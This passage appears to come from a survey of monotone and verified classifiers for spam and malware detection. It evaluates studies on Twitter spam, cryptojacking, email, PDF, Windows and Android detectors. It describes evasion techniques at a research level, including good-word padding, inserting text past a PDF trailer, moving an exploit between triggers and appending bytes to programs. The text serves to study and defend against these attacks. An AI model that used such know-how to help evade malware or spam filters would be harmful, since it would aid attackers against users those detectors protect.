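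### Keeping or dropping the low-cost features

A simpler defence is to train without the four low-cost features. A tree ensemble trained this way had a TPR of 79.9%, compared with 97.6% for a logic ensemble that kept the features under a constraint. Chen and colleagues take this gap as a reason to constrain such features instead of removing them.

The argument is convincing as long as most spammers don't change those features. When they do, the ensemble without the features still catches 79.9% of spam links, because it doesn't use them. The constrained ensemble guarantees a verdict only for links it flags with high confidence. To be provably better under attack, it would need to flag more than 79.9% of all spam links with high confidence, and its TPR of 97.6% doesn't show whether it does.

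The link experiments also treat only four features as low-cost. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* rated just three of the same 25 features as high-cost to raise or lower. The stability and high-confidence properties don't limit the effect of changing the other 18, although a determined spammer might be able to change some of them.

### Cryptojacking

Cryptojacking is the easiest of the three tasks. The unconstrained detectors had FPRs of 0.2–0.3%, and so did some verified ones. The detector with all four properties had an FPR of 3.2%. Part of this increase may again come from training, since rescaling the monotone XGBoost model would have met the same four requirements at an FPR of 0.3%.

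*Outguard* ran its detector on the million most popular websites and found that 6,302 of them, or 0.6%, were cryptojacking. These figures allow a rough estimate of what the rise in FPR would mean in use. If both kinds of detector caught all 6,302 sites, a crawl of the same million would also flag about 3,000 harmless sites at an FPR of 0.3%, or roughly one for every two real cases. At an FPR of 3.2%, it would flag about 31,800, or five for every real case. Someone would have to inspect these harmless sites, or a browser would wrongly block them.

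An FPR from a small dataset may not carry over to the web. *Outguard* reports an FPR of 1.1% for its detector. At that rate, scanning a million sites would produce about 11,000 false alarms, more than the total number of sites it reported. Either the detector made fewer mistakes on ordinary websites than on its test data, or the researchers removed many false alarms afterwards.

The dataset is also too small to measure such low false positive rates precisely. If the test set had 600 benign sites, an FPR of 0.3% would mean two false alarms and 3.2% would mean 19. The rise from 0.3% to 3.2% is too large to be chance, but the difference between 0.2% and 0.3% would be a single website.

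### Smaller stability constants

Chen and colleagues also trained detectors with the stability constant c set to 8, 4 and 2. Detection got worse as the constant shrank, which they present as a trade-off between robustness and accuracy.

But rescaling the 8-stable detector's scores would give a 2-stable detector with exactly the same accuracy, so the property doesn't require this trade-off. Training didn't produce such a detector, probably because the usual loss penalizes small scores.

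The rescaled detector would protect no more spam than before. The detector trained with c = 2 might protect more, if many spam accounts still score above 2. The protected share at each constant would show whether the loss in detection was worthwhile.

### DL2 networks and training time

DL2 was the main alternative for properties other than monotonicity, and every DL2 network for spam links had counterexamples. This isn't surprising, because DL2 looks for violations only near its training examples, while the property must also hold for inputs unlike any of them. DL2 also adds its penalty to the classification loss, so training can leave a few violations in place if that improves accuracy. The comparison shows only that penalties alone did not deliver global guarantees on these data, not that neural networks cannot satisfy the properties.

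The proofs took a lot of computing time. Ordinary XGBoost training took about one minute, while booster-fixer training took a median of 25 minutes on cryptojacking and 29 hours on accounts. On links it took a median of three days, more than 4,000 times as long as XGBoost. The times grow with the number of features and the size of the dataset.

Three days of training is acceptable for a detector that a company replaces every few months, but awkward for one that has to learn from yesterday's spam. It also limits how many training settings a developer can try, which could explain part of the loss in detection. A defender can test thousands of XGBoost configurations in the time that booster-fixer training needs for one link detector.

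### What the evaluation can't show

Drift is part of the argument for global properties, but Chen and colleagues split their datasets at random, so the training and test sets cover the same period. The experiments can't show how well a verified detector works on later data. Its constraints might help, because they stop it from relying heavily on features that spammers change. They might also do nothing against new kinds of spam, just as a monotone detector can miss malware that hasn't been edited at all.

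Random splits can also make detection look too easy. In the link data, some features describe a whole group of connected redirect chains, so links in the same group share the same values for those features. A random split can put some of these links in the training set and others in the test set, and a detector can then recognise the group without having learned anything about spam in general. This may be one reason why ordinary XGBoost catches 99.0%. Keeping each group on one side of the split, or training on earlier links and testing on later ones, would test every model in the table better.

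The spam accounts also represent only some spammers. Lee and colleagues found them using decoy accounts, so spammers who avoided the decoys are missing. They collected the accounts about ten years before the 2021 experiments.

A larger gap is that the tests check whether the properties hold but don't measure how much evasion they prevent. For example, the ordinary XGBoost detector of spam accounts failed the 8-stability check, but this doesn't show how many real spam accounts could escape detection by editing a low-cost feature. The experiments therefore give a fairly precise estimate of how much performance the guarantees sacrifice, but hardly any evidence of how much they help.

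Working out which detector catches more spam overall requires both detectors' detection rates on accounts that spammers have edited to evade detection, and these are missing. The ordinary detector catches 87.0% of unedited spam accounts, and the detector with five verified properties catches 81.6%. Suppose, for illustration, that they catch 50% and 75% of edited ones. If a share q of spammers edit their accounts, the verified detector catches more spam overall when 25q is larger than 5.4(1 − q), which is true when q is above about 18%. If its advantage on edited accounts were only five points, q would have to exceed 52%.

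*Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* comes closer to measuring the benefit. It trains link detectors with a method that accounts for the cost of changing each feature, then tests whether they are more costly to evade than the ordinary model for an attacker who knows the whole model. The test does not prove anything about all inputs, and its result depends on the assumed costs. A similar attack on the 2021 detectors, limited to edits that a spammer could really make, would have shown how often the verified detectors withstand attacks that defeat the ordinary ones.

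### Later work with the same data and properties

Later researchers have reused the datasets and the properties more than the training method. The REGLO comparison by Fu and colleagues comes closest to an independent replication, and it confirms the method's slowness more than its accuracy. Chandra and colleagues cite the 2021 paper in their work on glitches. *SMiLE* has benchmarks for monotonicity, fairness and robustness, but its robustness test is recognising handwritten zeros, so it is unknown how well its networks would detect spam.

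*Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* reused the most from the earlier work. It kept both Twitter datasets and the same low-cost features and constants, and trained boosted ensembles whose structure makes them easy to check. For each input in the test set, a program checked stability, the bound of 3.89 on score drops, and small neighbourhood.

All test inputs passed every check. The checks took at most three seconds for the 4,000 accounts and at most 12 seconds for the 63,401 links. The models scored at most two points lower in accuracy and three points lower in F1, which combines the TPR with the share of alarms that are correct, than the best ordinary boosted ensembles. The paper calls these losses negligible. But the stable link detector's accuracy fell from about 99% to 97%, which roughly tripled the number of wrong labels.

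These are local results, so they don't cover accounts outside the test set. The paper leaves global verification to future work. It also tests stability on a single feature per dataset: tweets per day for accounts and tweet count for links.

A global proof should be easy for that single feature. Because an attacker can set it to any value, it can appear in only one tree under the paper's rule about well-separated thresholds, so changing it alters no other tree's output. If that tree's highest and lowest leaf values differ by at most 8, the ensemble is 8-stable in that feature for every possible account, and a program can check this in one pass through the leaves. If they differ by more, the program can determine whether the ensemble is 8-stable by comparing the pairs of leaves that the feature can switch between.

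The restriction on low-cost features resembles the feature scheduling of Chen and colleagues. Here the stable detector of spam accounts had an accuracy of 95%, the same as the ordinary model after rounding. The two results don't conflict, because one low-cost feature in one tree is a much weaker requirement than five properties at once. A developer who needs stability in a few features could try this restriction first, since it doesn't require a search for counterexamples during training.

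## Monotone classifiers for email spam and PDF files

Anyone can add words to an email or pages to a PDF file for free, whereas Twitter spammers have to buy followers and wait for accounts to age. A monotone classifier stops such additions from lowering the score. Experiments on email and PDF files show how much this reduces detection and which attacks still work.

### How spammers find good words

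The good-word attack pads a spam message with words typical of legitimate mail. Lowd and Meek describe how a spammer with an account behind the filter can find these words. The spammer first finds two messages that differ in a single word, one that the filter blocks and one that it lets through, then adds dictionary words to the blocked message one at a time. Every word that gets the message through is a good word.

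This search took about 4,300 test messages against a maximum entropy filter, a form of logistic regression. Twenty of the words were then enough to get half of the blocked spam through. A longer search with about 69,000 test messages found stronger words, and nine of those were enough. Getting half of the blocked spam past the study's other filter, a naive Bayes filter, took 29 words. The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than the naive Bayes filter, but it was easier to evade because its largest negative weights were several times as large.

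Lowd and Meek found only one remedy, frequent retraining. Padding spam with extra words made the maximum entropy filter block over 99% less of it, and retraining on padded messages reversed almost all of that loss. But retraining works only if the filter learns new words faster than spammers find them, an assumption the study did not test.

### Non-negative weights on email

If a linear spam filter has no negative weights, adding words to a message cannot lower its spam score. Fleshman and colleagues tested this on two public collections of email, the TREC corpora of 2006 (37,822 messages) and 2007 (75,419 messages), about two thirds of them spam. They represented each message by which of the 10,000 most common words it contained. For each corpus they trained an ordinary logistic regression model and one with non-negative weights. Their simulated spammer knew every weight and added the words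 with the most negative weights.

| Corpus and filter | Accuracy | Spam caught | Legitimate mail flagged (estimate) | Spam that evades the filter after padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006, ordinary | 96.5% | 99.3% | 5% | 100%, with 7 words |
| 2006, non-negative | 82.6% | 82.0% | 15% | none |
| 2007, ordinary | 99.7% | 99.9% | under 1% | 100%, with 4 words |
| 2007, non-negative | 93.6% | 94.0% | 7–8% | none |

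The last column counts only messages that the filter caught before the attack. Fleshman and colleagues don't report false positive rates, so the rates here are estimated from the precision they report, which is the share of flagged messages that are spam. The estimates assume that the test messages have the same proportion of spam as the whole corpus.

The defence works against padding, but it blocks many more legitimate emails. Out of 100 legitimate emails, the non-negative 2006 filter would block about 15 and the ordinary one about five. Raising the threshold would reduce these false alarms, but the filter would then catch less than the 82% of spam it catches now.

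Padding is so effective against the ordinary filter that the non-negative filter can still catch more spam overall. It does so once about 17% of the 2006 spam or about 6% of the 2007 spam is padded. It also compares well with an earlier defence, which caught 74.3% of the 2006 spam when spammers padded their messages. But none of these comparisons holds the false positive rate fixed.

Part of the loss probably comes from long legitimate messages such as newsletters, in which many words each raise the spam score a little and none can lower it.

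Fleshman and colleagues suggest using the ordinary model by default and switching to the constrained one during an attack, which they would detect by the constrained model's low confidence. That signal is doubtful, because additions can't lower a monotone model's confidence. A simpler rule is to flag every message that either model flags. Any message the monotone model flags then stays flagged, whatever the spammer adds, and the ordinary model catches much of the remaining unpadded spam. But this rule combines the false alarms of both models, so the monotone model would need a high threshold.

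No version of this defence covers spammers who remove words. They can write "vi@gra" for "Viagra", which removes the word from the feature list and lowers the score, but people still understand the message. This trick was already common when Lowd and Meek wrote. Spammers can also have a language model rewrite the whole message, which adds and removes many words at once.

### The same constraint on raw bytes

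Fleshman and colleagues also tested non-negative weights on Windows programs, training on two million files. Appending bytes to 1,000 malicious files got 95.4% of them past MalConv, a neural network that reads a program's raw bytes. Only 0.6% got past the non-negative version, whose accuracy was 89.4% instead of 94.1%. They also tested a linear model that looks for short byte sequences. Adding 41 sequences always evaded the ordinary version and never evaded the non-negative one, whose accuracy was 91.1% instead of 95.5%.

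The 0.6% should have been zero, but MalConv extends every file to a fixed length with a special padding value, and the network had learned to treat padding as slight evidence of malice, probably because malicious files in the training data were shorter on average. Appended bytes replaced some of the padding, so the feature map turned an addition to the file into a removal of that evidence. Fleshman and colleagues propose making the padding value have no effect on the classification.

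### From a PDF file to a set of paths

A PDF file is a collection of objects, such as pages, fonts, images and scripts, that refer to each other by number. A PDF reader starts at a root object and follows named entries to the rest. For example, /Pages leads to the document's pages, and /OpenAction leads to the action to perform when someone opens the file. Malicious PDFs often use an entry like /OpenAction to run JavaScript that exploits a flaw in the reader.

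A structural path is the chain of names that leads to an object in a PDF file, such as /Root/OpenAction/JS. Hidost, a PDF malware detector, uses one binary feature per path, set to 1 if the file contains that path. Of about nine million different paths found, it uses only the 6,087 that occurred in at least 1,000 files.

Adding objects to a malicious PDF is easy because they rarely interfere with the exploit, and a victim who opens the file is unlikely to care about extra pages or metadata. In *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) report that enlarging a malicious PDF to about seven megabytes got it past Gmail's scanner. Their conference slides on this work show that copying the pages of a benign document into a malicious PDF also got it past the scanner, and that the file was still malicious.

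Features that record the presence of something, such as a path, suit monotonicity because adding an object normally turns features on and turns none off. There may be an exception, because the extractor records only the shortest path to each object. If an attacker adds an entry near the root that points to an exploit deep in the file, the exploit's old, longer path should disappear from the feature list. Recording every path to each object would close this gap.

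### The attack on PDFrate

*Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier*, by Šrndić and Laskov, describes an attack on PDFrate, a detector that was running as a public website. PDFrate describes a file by 202 features, such as its size, the number of fonts and the length of the author's name. It scans the raw bytes from beginning to end. A PDF reader instead starts at the end of the file, where a short block called the trailer gives the position of a table of all objects. Šrndić and Laskov inserted text between this table and the trailer. PDF readers skip this text, so the exploit still works, but PDFrate includes it when computing the features.

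The attack adjusted text inserted into 100 malicious files to make them resemble benign ones. PDFrate had scored 97 of the original files at 100%. The median score fell to about 33% when the attackers knew only some of the features, and to about 28% when they also had the training data and knew the type of classifier. PDFrate's training data included the 100 original files, which should have made them harder to disguise.

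A copy of PDFrate retrained on examples of one attack resisted that attack, but its accuracy against a different one was below 10%. Monotonicity would protect against every attack that only increases feature values, including ones nobody has thought of yet.

However, adding monotone constraints to PDFrate's own features would have stopped only part of this attack. Constraints would work for the 33 features that the inserted text could raise but not lower. The text could set another 35 to almost any value. For example, PDFrate uses the length of the last author name in the file, so inserting a three-letter name after a ten-letter one cuts that feature from ten to three. A detector that is monotone in this feature is still open to the edit, so the designer has to drop such features or redefine them, for instance by using the longest author name in the file.

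A related experiment suggests that simpler features improve robustness. *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* tested a close copy of PDFrate against EvadeML, an evolutionary attack that inserts, deletes and swaps objects at random and keeps the changes that work. With numerical features, the classifier withstood the attack on 2 of 100 malicious files. When the features recorded only whether each value was zero, it withstood the attack on all 100. This classifier was not monotone, so the result does not prove robustness to other attacks.

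### Monotone trees on PDF files

Chen and colleagues trained classifiers on Contagio, a public collection of malicious and benign PDFs, using 3,514 structural paths as features. They used 13,192 files for training and 6,146 for testing. Their monotone models followed the method of Incer and colleagues, with boosted trees of depth 2 in which adding a path can never lower the score.

The monotone model with 100 trees was 99.04% accurate with an FPR of 1.78%, while an ordinary neural network was 99.95% accurate with an FPR of 0.07%. The monotone model flagged about 48 of the 2,698 benign test PDFs, against two for the network, and missed about 11 of the 3,448 malicious ones, against one. Its accuracy was less than one percentage point lower, but it raised about 24 times as many false alarms.

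The study also trained neural networks to resist particular edits. It divided the paths into 42 subtrees, one for each entry directly under the root, such as /Pages or /OpenAction. An edit within one subtree can be large, since the /Pages subtree contains 1,195 paths. Training penalised the worst outcome the permitted edits could produce for each malicious training file. A verifier then calculated the share of malicious test files that were certain to stay flagged under every permitted edit.

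| Classifier | FPR | Inserting in one subtree | Inserting anywhere | Deleting in one subtree | Deleting in two subtrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.07% | 0% | 0% | 90.3% | 49.8% |
| Monotone, 100 trees | 1.78% | 99.0% | 99.0% | 7.7% | 0% |
| Network trained for one-subtree edits | 0.56% | 91.9% | 0% | 99.7% | 85.3% |
| Network trained for unlimited insertion | 1.93% | 91.9% | 99.2% | 62.7% | 6.1% |
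| Network trained for both | 1.89% | 99.0% | 89.0% | 99.0% | 58.6% |

Three of these figures are too low. For the monotone trees, Chen and colleagues entered the accuracy on all test files, including benign ones, in both insertion columns. Insertion can't make a monotone model miss a malicious file it already flags, so both columns should show the TPR, about 99.7%. The network trained for unlimited insertion must also do better than 91.9% in the column for one subtree, because any file it still detects after insertion anywhere is also detected after insertion in one subtree.

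All three classifiers that resist unlimited insertion have FPRs between 1.7% and 2%, although one is a tree ensemble and two are neural networks. This suggests that the property itself causes most of the false alarms, by making the classifiers flag benign PDFs that contain every path of a malicious PDF they detect. The study doesn't report how many such PDFs the data contain.

### Deleting and moving the exploit

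The monotone models do worst against deletion. Deleting content within one subtree could change the verdict to benign for at least 91% of the malicious test files, and deleting content within two subtrees could do so for all of them.

Monotonicity partly explains why the monotone classifier is vulnerable to deletion. A file with no paths has the lowest possible score, so a monotone classifier that labels any file benign must also label the empty file benign, and deleting enough content will always evade it. The ordinary network can treat a nearly empty file as suspicious, which fits with malicious PDFs often containing little besides the exploit.

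The deletion figures make the monotone models look weaker than they are, because many of these deletions remove the exploit, and a detector is right to call the resulting file benign. Chen and colleagues used an integer program to find the fewest feature changes that evade each monotone model. It succeeded on all 3,416 malicious feature lists tested, with at most 15 changes. They then turned 495 of the results back into PDF files, and none was still malicious.

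An improved version of the EvadeML attack tests every variant in a sandbox, an isolated machine that shows whether the exploit still runs. It evaded the ordinary network on all 495 malicious files it started from, with at most two edits each. The network trained for one-subtree edits took up to 43 edits to evade. The attack was ineffective against the monotone model because it learned to delete content, which often destroyed the exploit.

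Chen and colleagues reversed this result with a small change to the attack. PDF files can trigger a script from several places, and the new edit moves the exploit from one to another, for example from /Root/OpenAction/JS to /Root/Pages/Kids/AA. After a single move, the monotone model detected only 29.7% of the files, and ten or fewer feature changes were enough to evade it on all of them. The move deletes a path that the model scores as suspicious and adds one that it scores as less suspicious. Against the network trained for both kinds of edit, a similar combined attack had succeeded on 56% of the files after three weeks.

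Another attack starts from a benign PDF and inserts the suspicious objects from a malicious one. The monotone model detected 48.8% of 250 such files, the network trained for both kinds of edit detected 50.8%, and the ordinary network detected none. Monotonicity guarantees detection only if the new file contains every path of some file that the classifier flags. Copying only the exploit leaves out the malware's other paths and can also change the exploit's position.

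### Unlimited insertion and bounded edits

The monotone guarantee covers malicious files that don't exist yet. If the model would flag a new PDF in its original form, it also flags that PDF with any number of paths added. The verified network results apply only to the files that the verifier checked. A defender can't extend them by checking each file on arrival, because verification would have to start from the original file, and the attacker sends only the edited version.

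The bounded guarantee covers deletion, which monotonicity does not. The network trained for one-subtree edits has a false positive rate of 0.56%, about a third of the monotone model's. An attack designed to spread its edits over many subtrees had to change at least 263 features to get any file past this network, while changing one feature was enough for some files against the monotone model. But the network's guarantee does not cover attackers who add content in many subtrees, and the verifier could not prove that even one malicious file would still be detected after unlimited insertion.

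No useful classifier can be robust to both unlimited insertion and unlimited deletion. An attacker could delete everything in a malicious file and insert the contents of a benign one, so a robust classifier would have to give every file the same label. A guarantee against both kinds of edit must therefore limit at least one of them, for example by forbidding deletions that break the exploit.

### Features that malware cannot drop

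One way to set that limit is to use conserved features, which an attacker can't change individually without breaking the malware. According to the conserved-features study, those in PDFs include the path to the script that carries the exploit, such as /OpenAction/JS, and paths that the script needs in order to run, such as /Names and /Pages in some files.

Monotonicity combines well with them. Let x be the feature list of a malicious PDF, and let x_C be the same list with every feature set to 0 except those that no working version of the malware can lose. Every working version x′ then has at least the values of x_C in every feature. For a monotone classifier,

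F(x′) ≥ F(x_C).

If F(x_C) is at least 0, the classifier flags every working version of the file, whatever the attacker adds or deletes. The defender can check this with one score per file, and the share of malicious files that pass is the share protected against both kinds of edit. This one score is not enough for a classifier without monotonicity, because an addition could still lower the file's score.

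This derivation has not been tested on PDFs, where it is likely to face difficulties. The study points out that conserved features may also be common in benign files. For example, a classifier that flags any file containing /Pages would flag nearly every document. A benign form that runs a harmless script on opening may share all the conserved paths of a simple exploit. The features that best separate the two classes are often signs of carelessness, such as a missing author, which attackers can easily fix.

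The definition also covers only changes to one feature at a time. When an attacker moves an exploit to another trigger, /OpenAction/JS disappears, another path appears, and the malware still works. Each trigger path is conserved on its own, but the exploit needs only one of them. The designer can replace these paths with a single feature that is on if any trigger runs a script, and that feature stays on when the exploit moves. Merging static and dynamic imports handles the same kind of swap in Windows programs.

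Merging paths doesn't help much without monotonicity. Hidost merges paths with the same meaning, yet an ordinary classifier on its features withstood EvadeML on only 2% of the test files, compared with 16% for Hidost's predecessor, which didn't merge them. Training against simulated feature changes raised these figures to 70% for Hidost and 62% for its predecessor, while training on EvadeML's output raised them to 98% and 96%.

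Whether a feature is conserved also depends on the extractor. The PDF format lets authors write any character of a name as a hexadecimal code, so a file can use the name /JavaScript without containing that string. A detector that searches the raw bytes will miss it, although the script still runs. An extractor that decodes names as a PDF reader does would still detect the feature.

### Where the evidence is old or missing

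The newest monotone detector, by Herzog and colleagues (2026), treats the paths in a PDF as a set, like the permissions of an Android app. They tested it only on Android apps and note that PDF attackers delete content as well as add it, so PDFs need their own evaluation. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested a monotone classifier on email or PDF files.

For email, the main evidence comes from a linear model on messages from 2006 and 2007. On Twitter accounts, requiring monotonicity reduced the performance of boosted trees far less than that of a linear model, so the 14-point drop in accuracy on the 2006 corpus may overstate how much accuracy a monotone email classifier has to lose.

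For PDFs, the measured loss in performance from monotonicity may be too low. Contagio is small, and ordinary classifiers label it almost perfectly. Incer and colleagues trained the same kind of monotone trees on Windows programs, using a dataset of more than a million, and found a 13-point loss in detection when they tested on later files. Results from one PDF collection can also fail to carry over to another. A classifier that Šrndić and Laskov trained on their own PDF collection was 99.5% accurate there but labelled only 61% of the Contagio files correctly. A test on recent PDFs in date order, with merged trigger features and an attack that moves the exploit, would give a much better estimate of both the performance loss and the protection.

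## Monotone detectors for Windows and Android malware

The evidence on email and PDF files comes from small or old collections. Researchers have tested monotone detectors for Windows programs and Android apps on much larger collections. In two of these studies they trained on earlier files and tested on later ones, which matches deployment, where a detector has to classify files newer than its training data.

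### A million Windows programs in date order

Incer and colleagues used 1.1 million programs that VirusTotal had scanned between 2011 and 2014, and counted a program as malicious if at least four antivirus products flagged it. For each of five dates, they trained on 500,000 earlier scans, with labels based only on antivirus results available by then, and tested on the next 40,000 scans.

The monotone model used boosted trees and about 100,000 features whose values attackers can't easily lower. On average, it caught 61.9% of the malware at a false positive rate of 1.0%, while an ordinary model with all 200,000 features caught 74.6% at a rate of 0.9%. The gap of 12.7 percentage points, which Incer and colleagues call the "cost of security", ranged from 8 to 20 points depending on the date. If padding always defeats the ordinary model, the monotone model catches more malware once attackers pad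 more than about 17% of samples.

About half of the test scans were of malware, far more than on a normal computer. In a set of 100,000 files, the monotone model would catch about 62 of 100 malicious files and raise about 1,000 false alarms.

The detection rates may also overstate how well the model detects new programs. The collection has about five scans per program, and the paper doesn't mention removing test programs that also appeared in the training data. In a separate test on a random split of 200,000 programs, each counted once, the monotone model caught only about 50% of the malware at the same FPR. That model also had fewer programs to learn from, so repeated scans may not explain the whole difference.

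Monotonicity didn't slow the models' decline over time. The monotone model from February 2014 caught 56.7% of the malware at first and 32.7% four months later, while the ordinary model's detection rate fell from 69.3% to 44.8%. Sometimes false alarms rose instead, as with the two models from July 2013, which both flagged more than 10% of benign programs by the following February.

### Dropped features or the constraint

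Incer and colleagues' monotone model uses fewer features than their ordinary model and is also constrained in how it uses them. They don't report an ordinary model trained on the reduced features, so it is unclear how much of the 12.7 points comes from each change.

Other experiments show that either change can substantially reduce detection performance. When Gimenez and colleagues trained ordinary boosted trees on 40 hand-picked features instead of the EMBER features, AUC fell by about five points, and adding the monotonicity constraint lowered it by another 16. On Android apps, Herzog and colleagues constrained boosted trees without changing the features, and F1 fell from 38.1% to 23.9%.

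The monotone Windows model also relied on information from outside the file. Its trees most often used a reputation score from the antivirus company Symantec, based on how often a program had run on other computers. A good score is hard for attackers to get, but also for developers of new legitimate programs. A defender without access to such scores would probably detect less malware.

### Blocking what either model flags

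Incer and colleagues also tested a combination that flags a program if either the monotone model or the ordinary model does. They set the monotone model to an FPR of about 0.5% and the combination to about 1.0%. Averaged over the five dates, the combination caught 75.2% of the malware, about the same as the ordinary model alone. Its monotone model caught 56.0%, and no edit that the guarantee covers can get those programs past the combination.

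The 13-point loss therefore occurs only when the monotone model is used alone. Using it alone would raise the protected share from 56.0% to 61.9%, but the combination catches more malware overall unless attackers pad more than about 69% of it.

### Microsoft's monotone models

In July 2019, Microsoft reported that it had added monotone models to its antivirus product, Defender, in late 2018. It credited the idea to Incer and colleagues. The first models were logistic regressions that could use only evidence of malice. By the time of the report, Microsoft was running three monotone classifiers alongside its ordinary models.

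Microsoft says that its monotone models detect less malware overall than its ordinary models but catch some that those miss. One of them "uniquely blocks" malware on an average of 200,000 devices a month. Microsoft doesn't report a false positive rate or how much malware the ordinary models catch, so the figure shows that the model catches additional malware but not how accurate it is.

Signed malware is one of the threats these models are meant to catch. The LockerGoga ransomware, which attackers used against industrial companies in early 2019, carried a digital signature that traced back to a trusted certificate authority. Attackers often obtain certificates for such malware by posing as registered businesses. Microsoft's monotone models ignore certificates, so a signature can't lower a program's malware score.

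In Incer and colleagues' model, a trusted signature still helps a program pass. Their list of trusted signers would exclude a business that an attacker had just impersonated, but an attacker who stole a listed company's signing key could use it to lower the score.

Microsoft's documentation still listed "adversary-hardened monotonic models" in 2025. This is weak evidence of how Defender works now, because the same sentence appears in *Inside out*, Microsoft's 2019 overview of the product. The documentation has no newer figures.

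### A monotone score inside a larger ensemble

Defender combines its models' scores with a stacked ensemble, in which another model takes them as inputs and makes the decision. An attacker who adds content can't lower a monotone model's score, but can lower the other scores and the final one.

Suppose m is the score of a monotone model and o the score of an ordinary one, both between 0 and 1, and the ensemble blocks a file if

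0.6m + 0.8o ≥ 0.5.

A file with m = 0.7 and o = 0.9 scores 1.14, so the ensemble blocks it. If the attacker pads the file until o is 0, m stays the same but the total falls to 0.42 and the file passes. Padding can't help if m is at least 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83, because 0.6m alone then reaches the 0.5 threshold. The ensemble therefore has something like the high-confidence property of Chen and colleagues, protecting only files that the monotone model flags with a high score.

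The monotone model offers no protection if its weight is too low. Under the rule 0.3m + 0.9o ≥ 0.5, even a monotone score of 1 would contribute only 0.3, which is too little to trigger a detection alone. Training could easily produce such weights, because the ordinary model is more accurate on unpadded files and the ensemble learns to rely on it. Blocking any file that either model flags avoids this problem, because the ordinary model can then add detections but can't cancel the monotone model's.

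Microsoft's posts don't include the ensemble's weights. Since one monotone model blocks some malware that nothing else does, its score must be enough to decide the verdict for at least some files. If the ensemble's output never falls when one of its inputs rises, a developer can find the protected files by setting every ordinary model's score to its minimum and checking which files the ensemble still blocks.

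Other steps can weaken the guarantee too. Defender's software on the device sends unknown threats to the cloud, where the monotone models run. If padding makes the software classify a malicious file as harmless, the monotone models may never receive it. A later rule that allows files with a good reputation could also overturn a correct verdict.

### Scoring a program while it runs

Antivirus software can also watch what a program does. *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* (Chistyakov, Lobacheva and colleagues, 2018) applies monotonicity to execution logs, which list events such as opening a file or starting another program. A new line in the log can never lower the models' malware score. An attacker therefore can't hide malicious actions by adding harmless ones, and a flagged program stays flagged as it keeps running.

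The method groups log entries into patterns, each consisting of some event types and all the file names or other details those events share. New entries can add details to a pattern or create new patterns, but cannot remove either. The model turns each pattern into a list of numbers using only non-negative weights, takes the largest value at each position across all patterns, and passes the result to a monotone classifier.

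Chistyakov and colleagues, most of them at the antivirus company Kaspersky, trained on 2.9 million logs from their own test system and tested on 1.2 million. On complete logs, the best monotone model had an AUC of 0.9938 and the ordinary model 0.999998. This means that the monotone model rated a benign program as more suspicious than a malicious one in about 0.6% of random pairs, and the ordinary model almost never did. The ordinary model's nearly perfect score suggests that these logs were easy to classify.

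They then scored each program after every new log line and kept its highest score, as a system that stops a program at the first warning would. The monotone models' results didn't change, because their highest score always comes at the end of the log. On a sample of 1,000 logs, the ordinary model's AUC fell to 0.51, about the same as guessing. It relied on evidence that a program is benign, which often appears late in a log, so many harmless programs looked malicious at some earlier point.

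A monotone detector's warning can still come too late to prevent all damage. In one ransomware example, the model's score crossed the threshold after about 350 events, by which time the program had already encrypted some files.

### Why ordinary networks lose evidence

In November 2026, Herzog and colleagues introduced MalSets, a monotone detector for Android apps that looks for evidence in a similar way. They start from DeepDrebin, a neural network with 10,000 yes-or-no features, one for each text string in its vocabulary.

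DeepDrebin's first layer stores 200 numbers for each string and adds them up, position by position, across all strings in the app. Herzog and colleagues call each position a channel. Evidence can get lost in this sum because one string's negative numbers can cancel another's positive ones.

A simplified detector might have two channels, A for malicious evidence and B for benign evidence, and a score of A − B. If the permission to send text messages adds 3 to A and nothing to B, an app with that permission scores 3, and the detector flags it. An attacker then inserts a library whose ten strings each add −0.4 to A and 0.5 to B. Channel A falls to −1, which the network replaces with 0, while channel B rises to 5. The score drops to −5, although the app can still send text messages.

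When Herzog and colleagues attacked DeepDrebin, the share of its malware-related channels that were active fell from 28% to 13%, and the share of its benign channels that were active rose from 18% to 29%.

### How MalSets keeps the strongest evidence

MalSets processes each string separately and then takes the largest value in each channel instead of the sum. In the example, channel A stays at 3, because the largest of 3 and ten copies of −0.4 is 3. Channel B rises only to 0.5, so the score is 2.5 and the app is still classified as malicious.

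Taking the maximum isn't enough, because an attacker can look for a string that gives B a value of 4, lowering the score to −1. Against a version of the detector that only takes maxima, an attacker who knew the whole model still succeeded more than 96% of the time. MalSets therefore gives the last layer non-negative weights. If the score is A + 0.2B − 2, for example, the original app scores 1 and the padded one 1.1.

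With both steps in place, adding strings never lowers the score. The part of the network that processes single strings needs no constraint, because adding a string doesn't change the values computed for the others. But in the log models of Chistyakov and colleagues, a pattern can gain details after the model has scored it, so the part that processes single patterns must be monotone too.

When Herzog and colleagues made only the weights in DeepDrebin's output layer non-negative, F1 fell from 37.5% to 17.5% and the attacker still evaded it every time. Making all its weights non-negative stopped the attacks but cut F1 to 13.1%.

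The maximum contributes less to detection than this comparison suggests. Herzog and colleagues also tested MalSets with sums instead of maximums, and the model stays monotone because its channel values are never negative. This version had an F1 of 36.3%, against 38.4% for MalSets. With a linear last layer, it adds up one non-negative weight per string, so it is a non-negative linear filter that calculates each weight from the string's text. A conventional non-negative linear model with 10,000 fixed strings reached an F1 of only 23.6%.

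### Strings that appear after training

Most detectors in the comparison use only about 28% of the strings in a typical app, because their vocabulary is fixed at 10,000 entries. MalSets instead uses a general text encoder, which turns any string into a list of numbers, so it can handle strings that first appear years after training.

This raised F1 from 42.9% to 48.1% without the monotone constraint and from 35.0% to 38.4% with it. The main experiments used an OpenAI encoder from 2024, which could have learned about apps from the test period. Three encoders that predate the dataset did about as well, so this is unlikely to explain the gain. One of the three only counts short sequences of characters, so the benefit seems to come from recognising strings that are spelled like known ones.

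### Thirty months of Android apps

Herzog and colleagues tested MalSets on 224,965 apps from the Google Play store, dated 2021 to 2024. An app counted as malicious if at least two antivirus products flagged it, which was true of about one app in ten. They trained each detector on apps from 2021, chose its settings using apps from the first half of 2022 and tested it on apps from the following 30 months. Every month, they also trained each detector on the correct labels of the 400 apps it had classified with the least confidence.

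The table shows what the monotone constraint did to each type of detector when nobody attacked it.

| Detector | Ordinary F1 | Monotone F1 | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 30.5% | 23.6% | 22.8% |
| Boosted trees | 38.1% | 23.9% | 37.2% |
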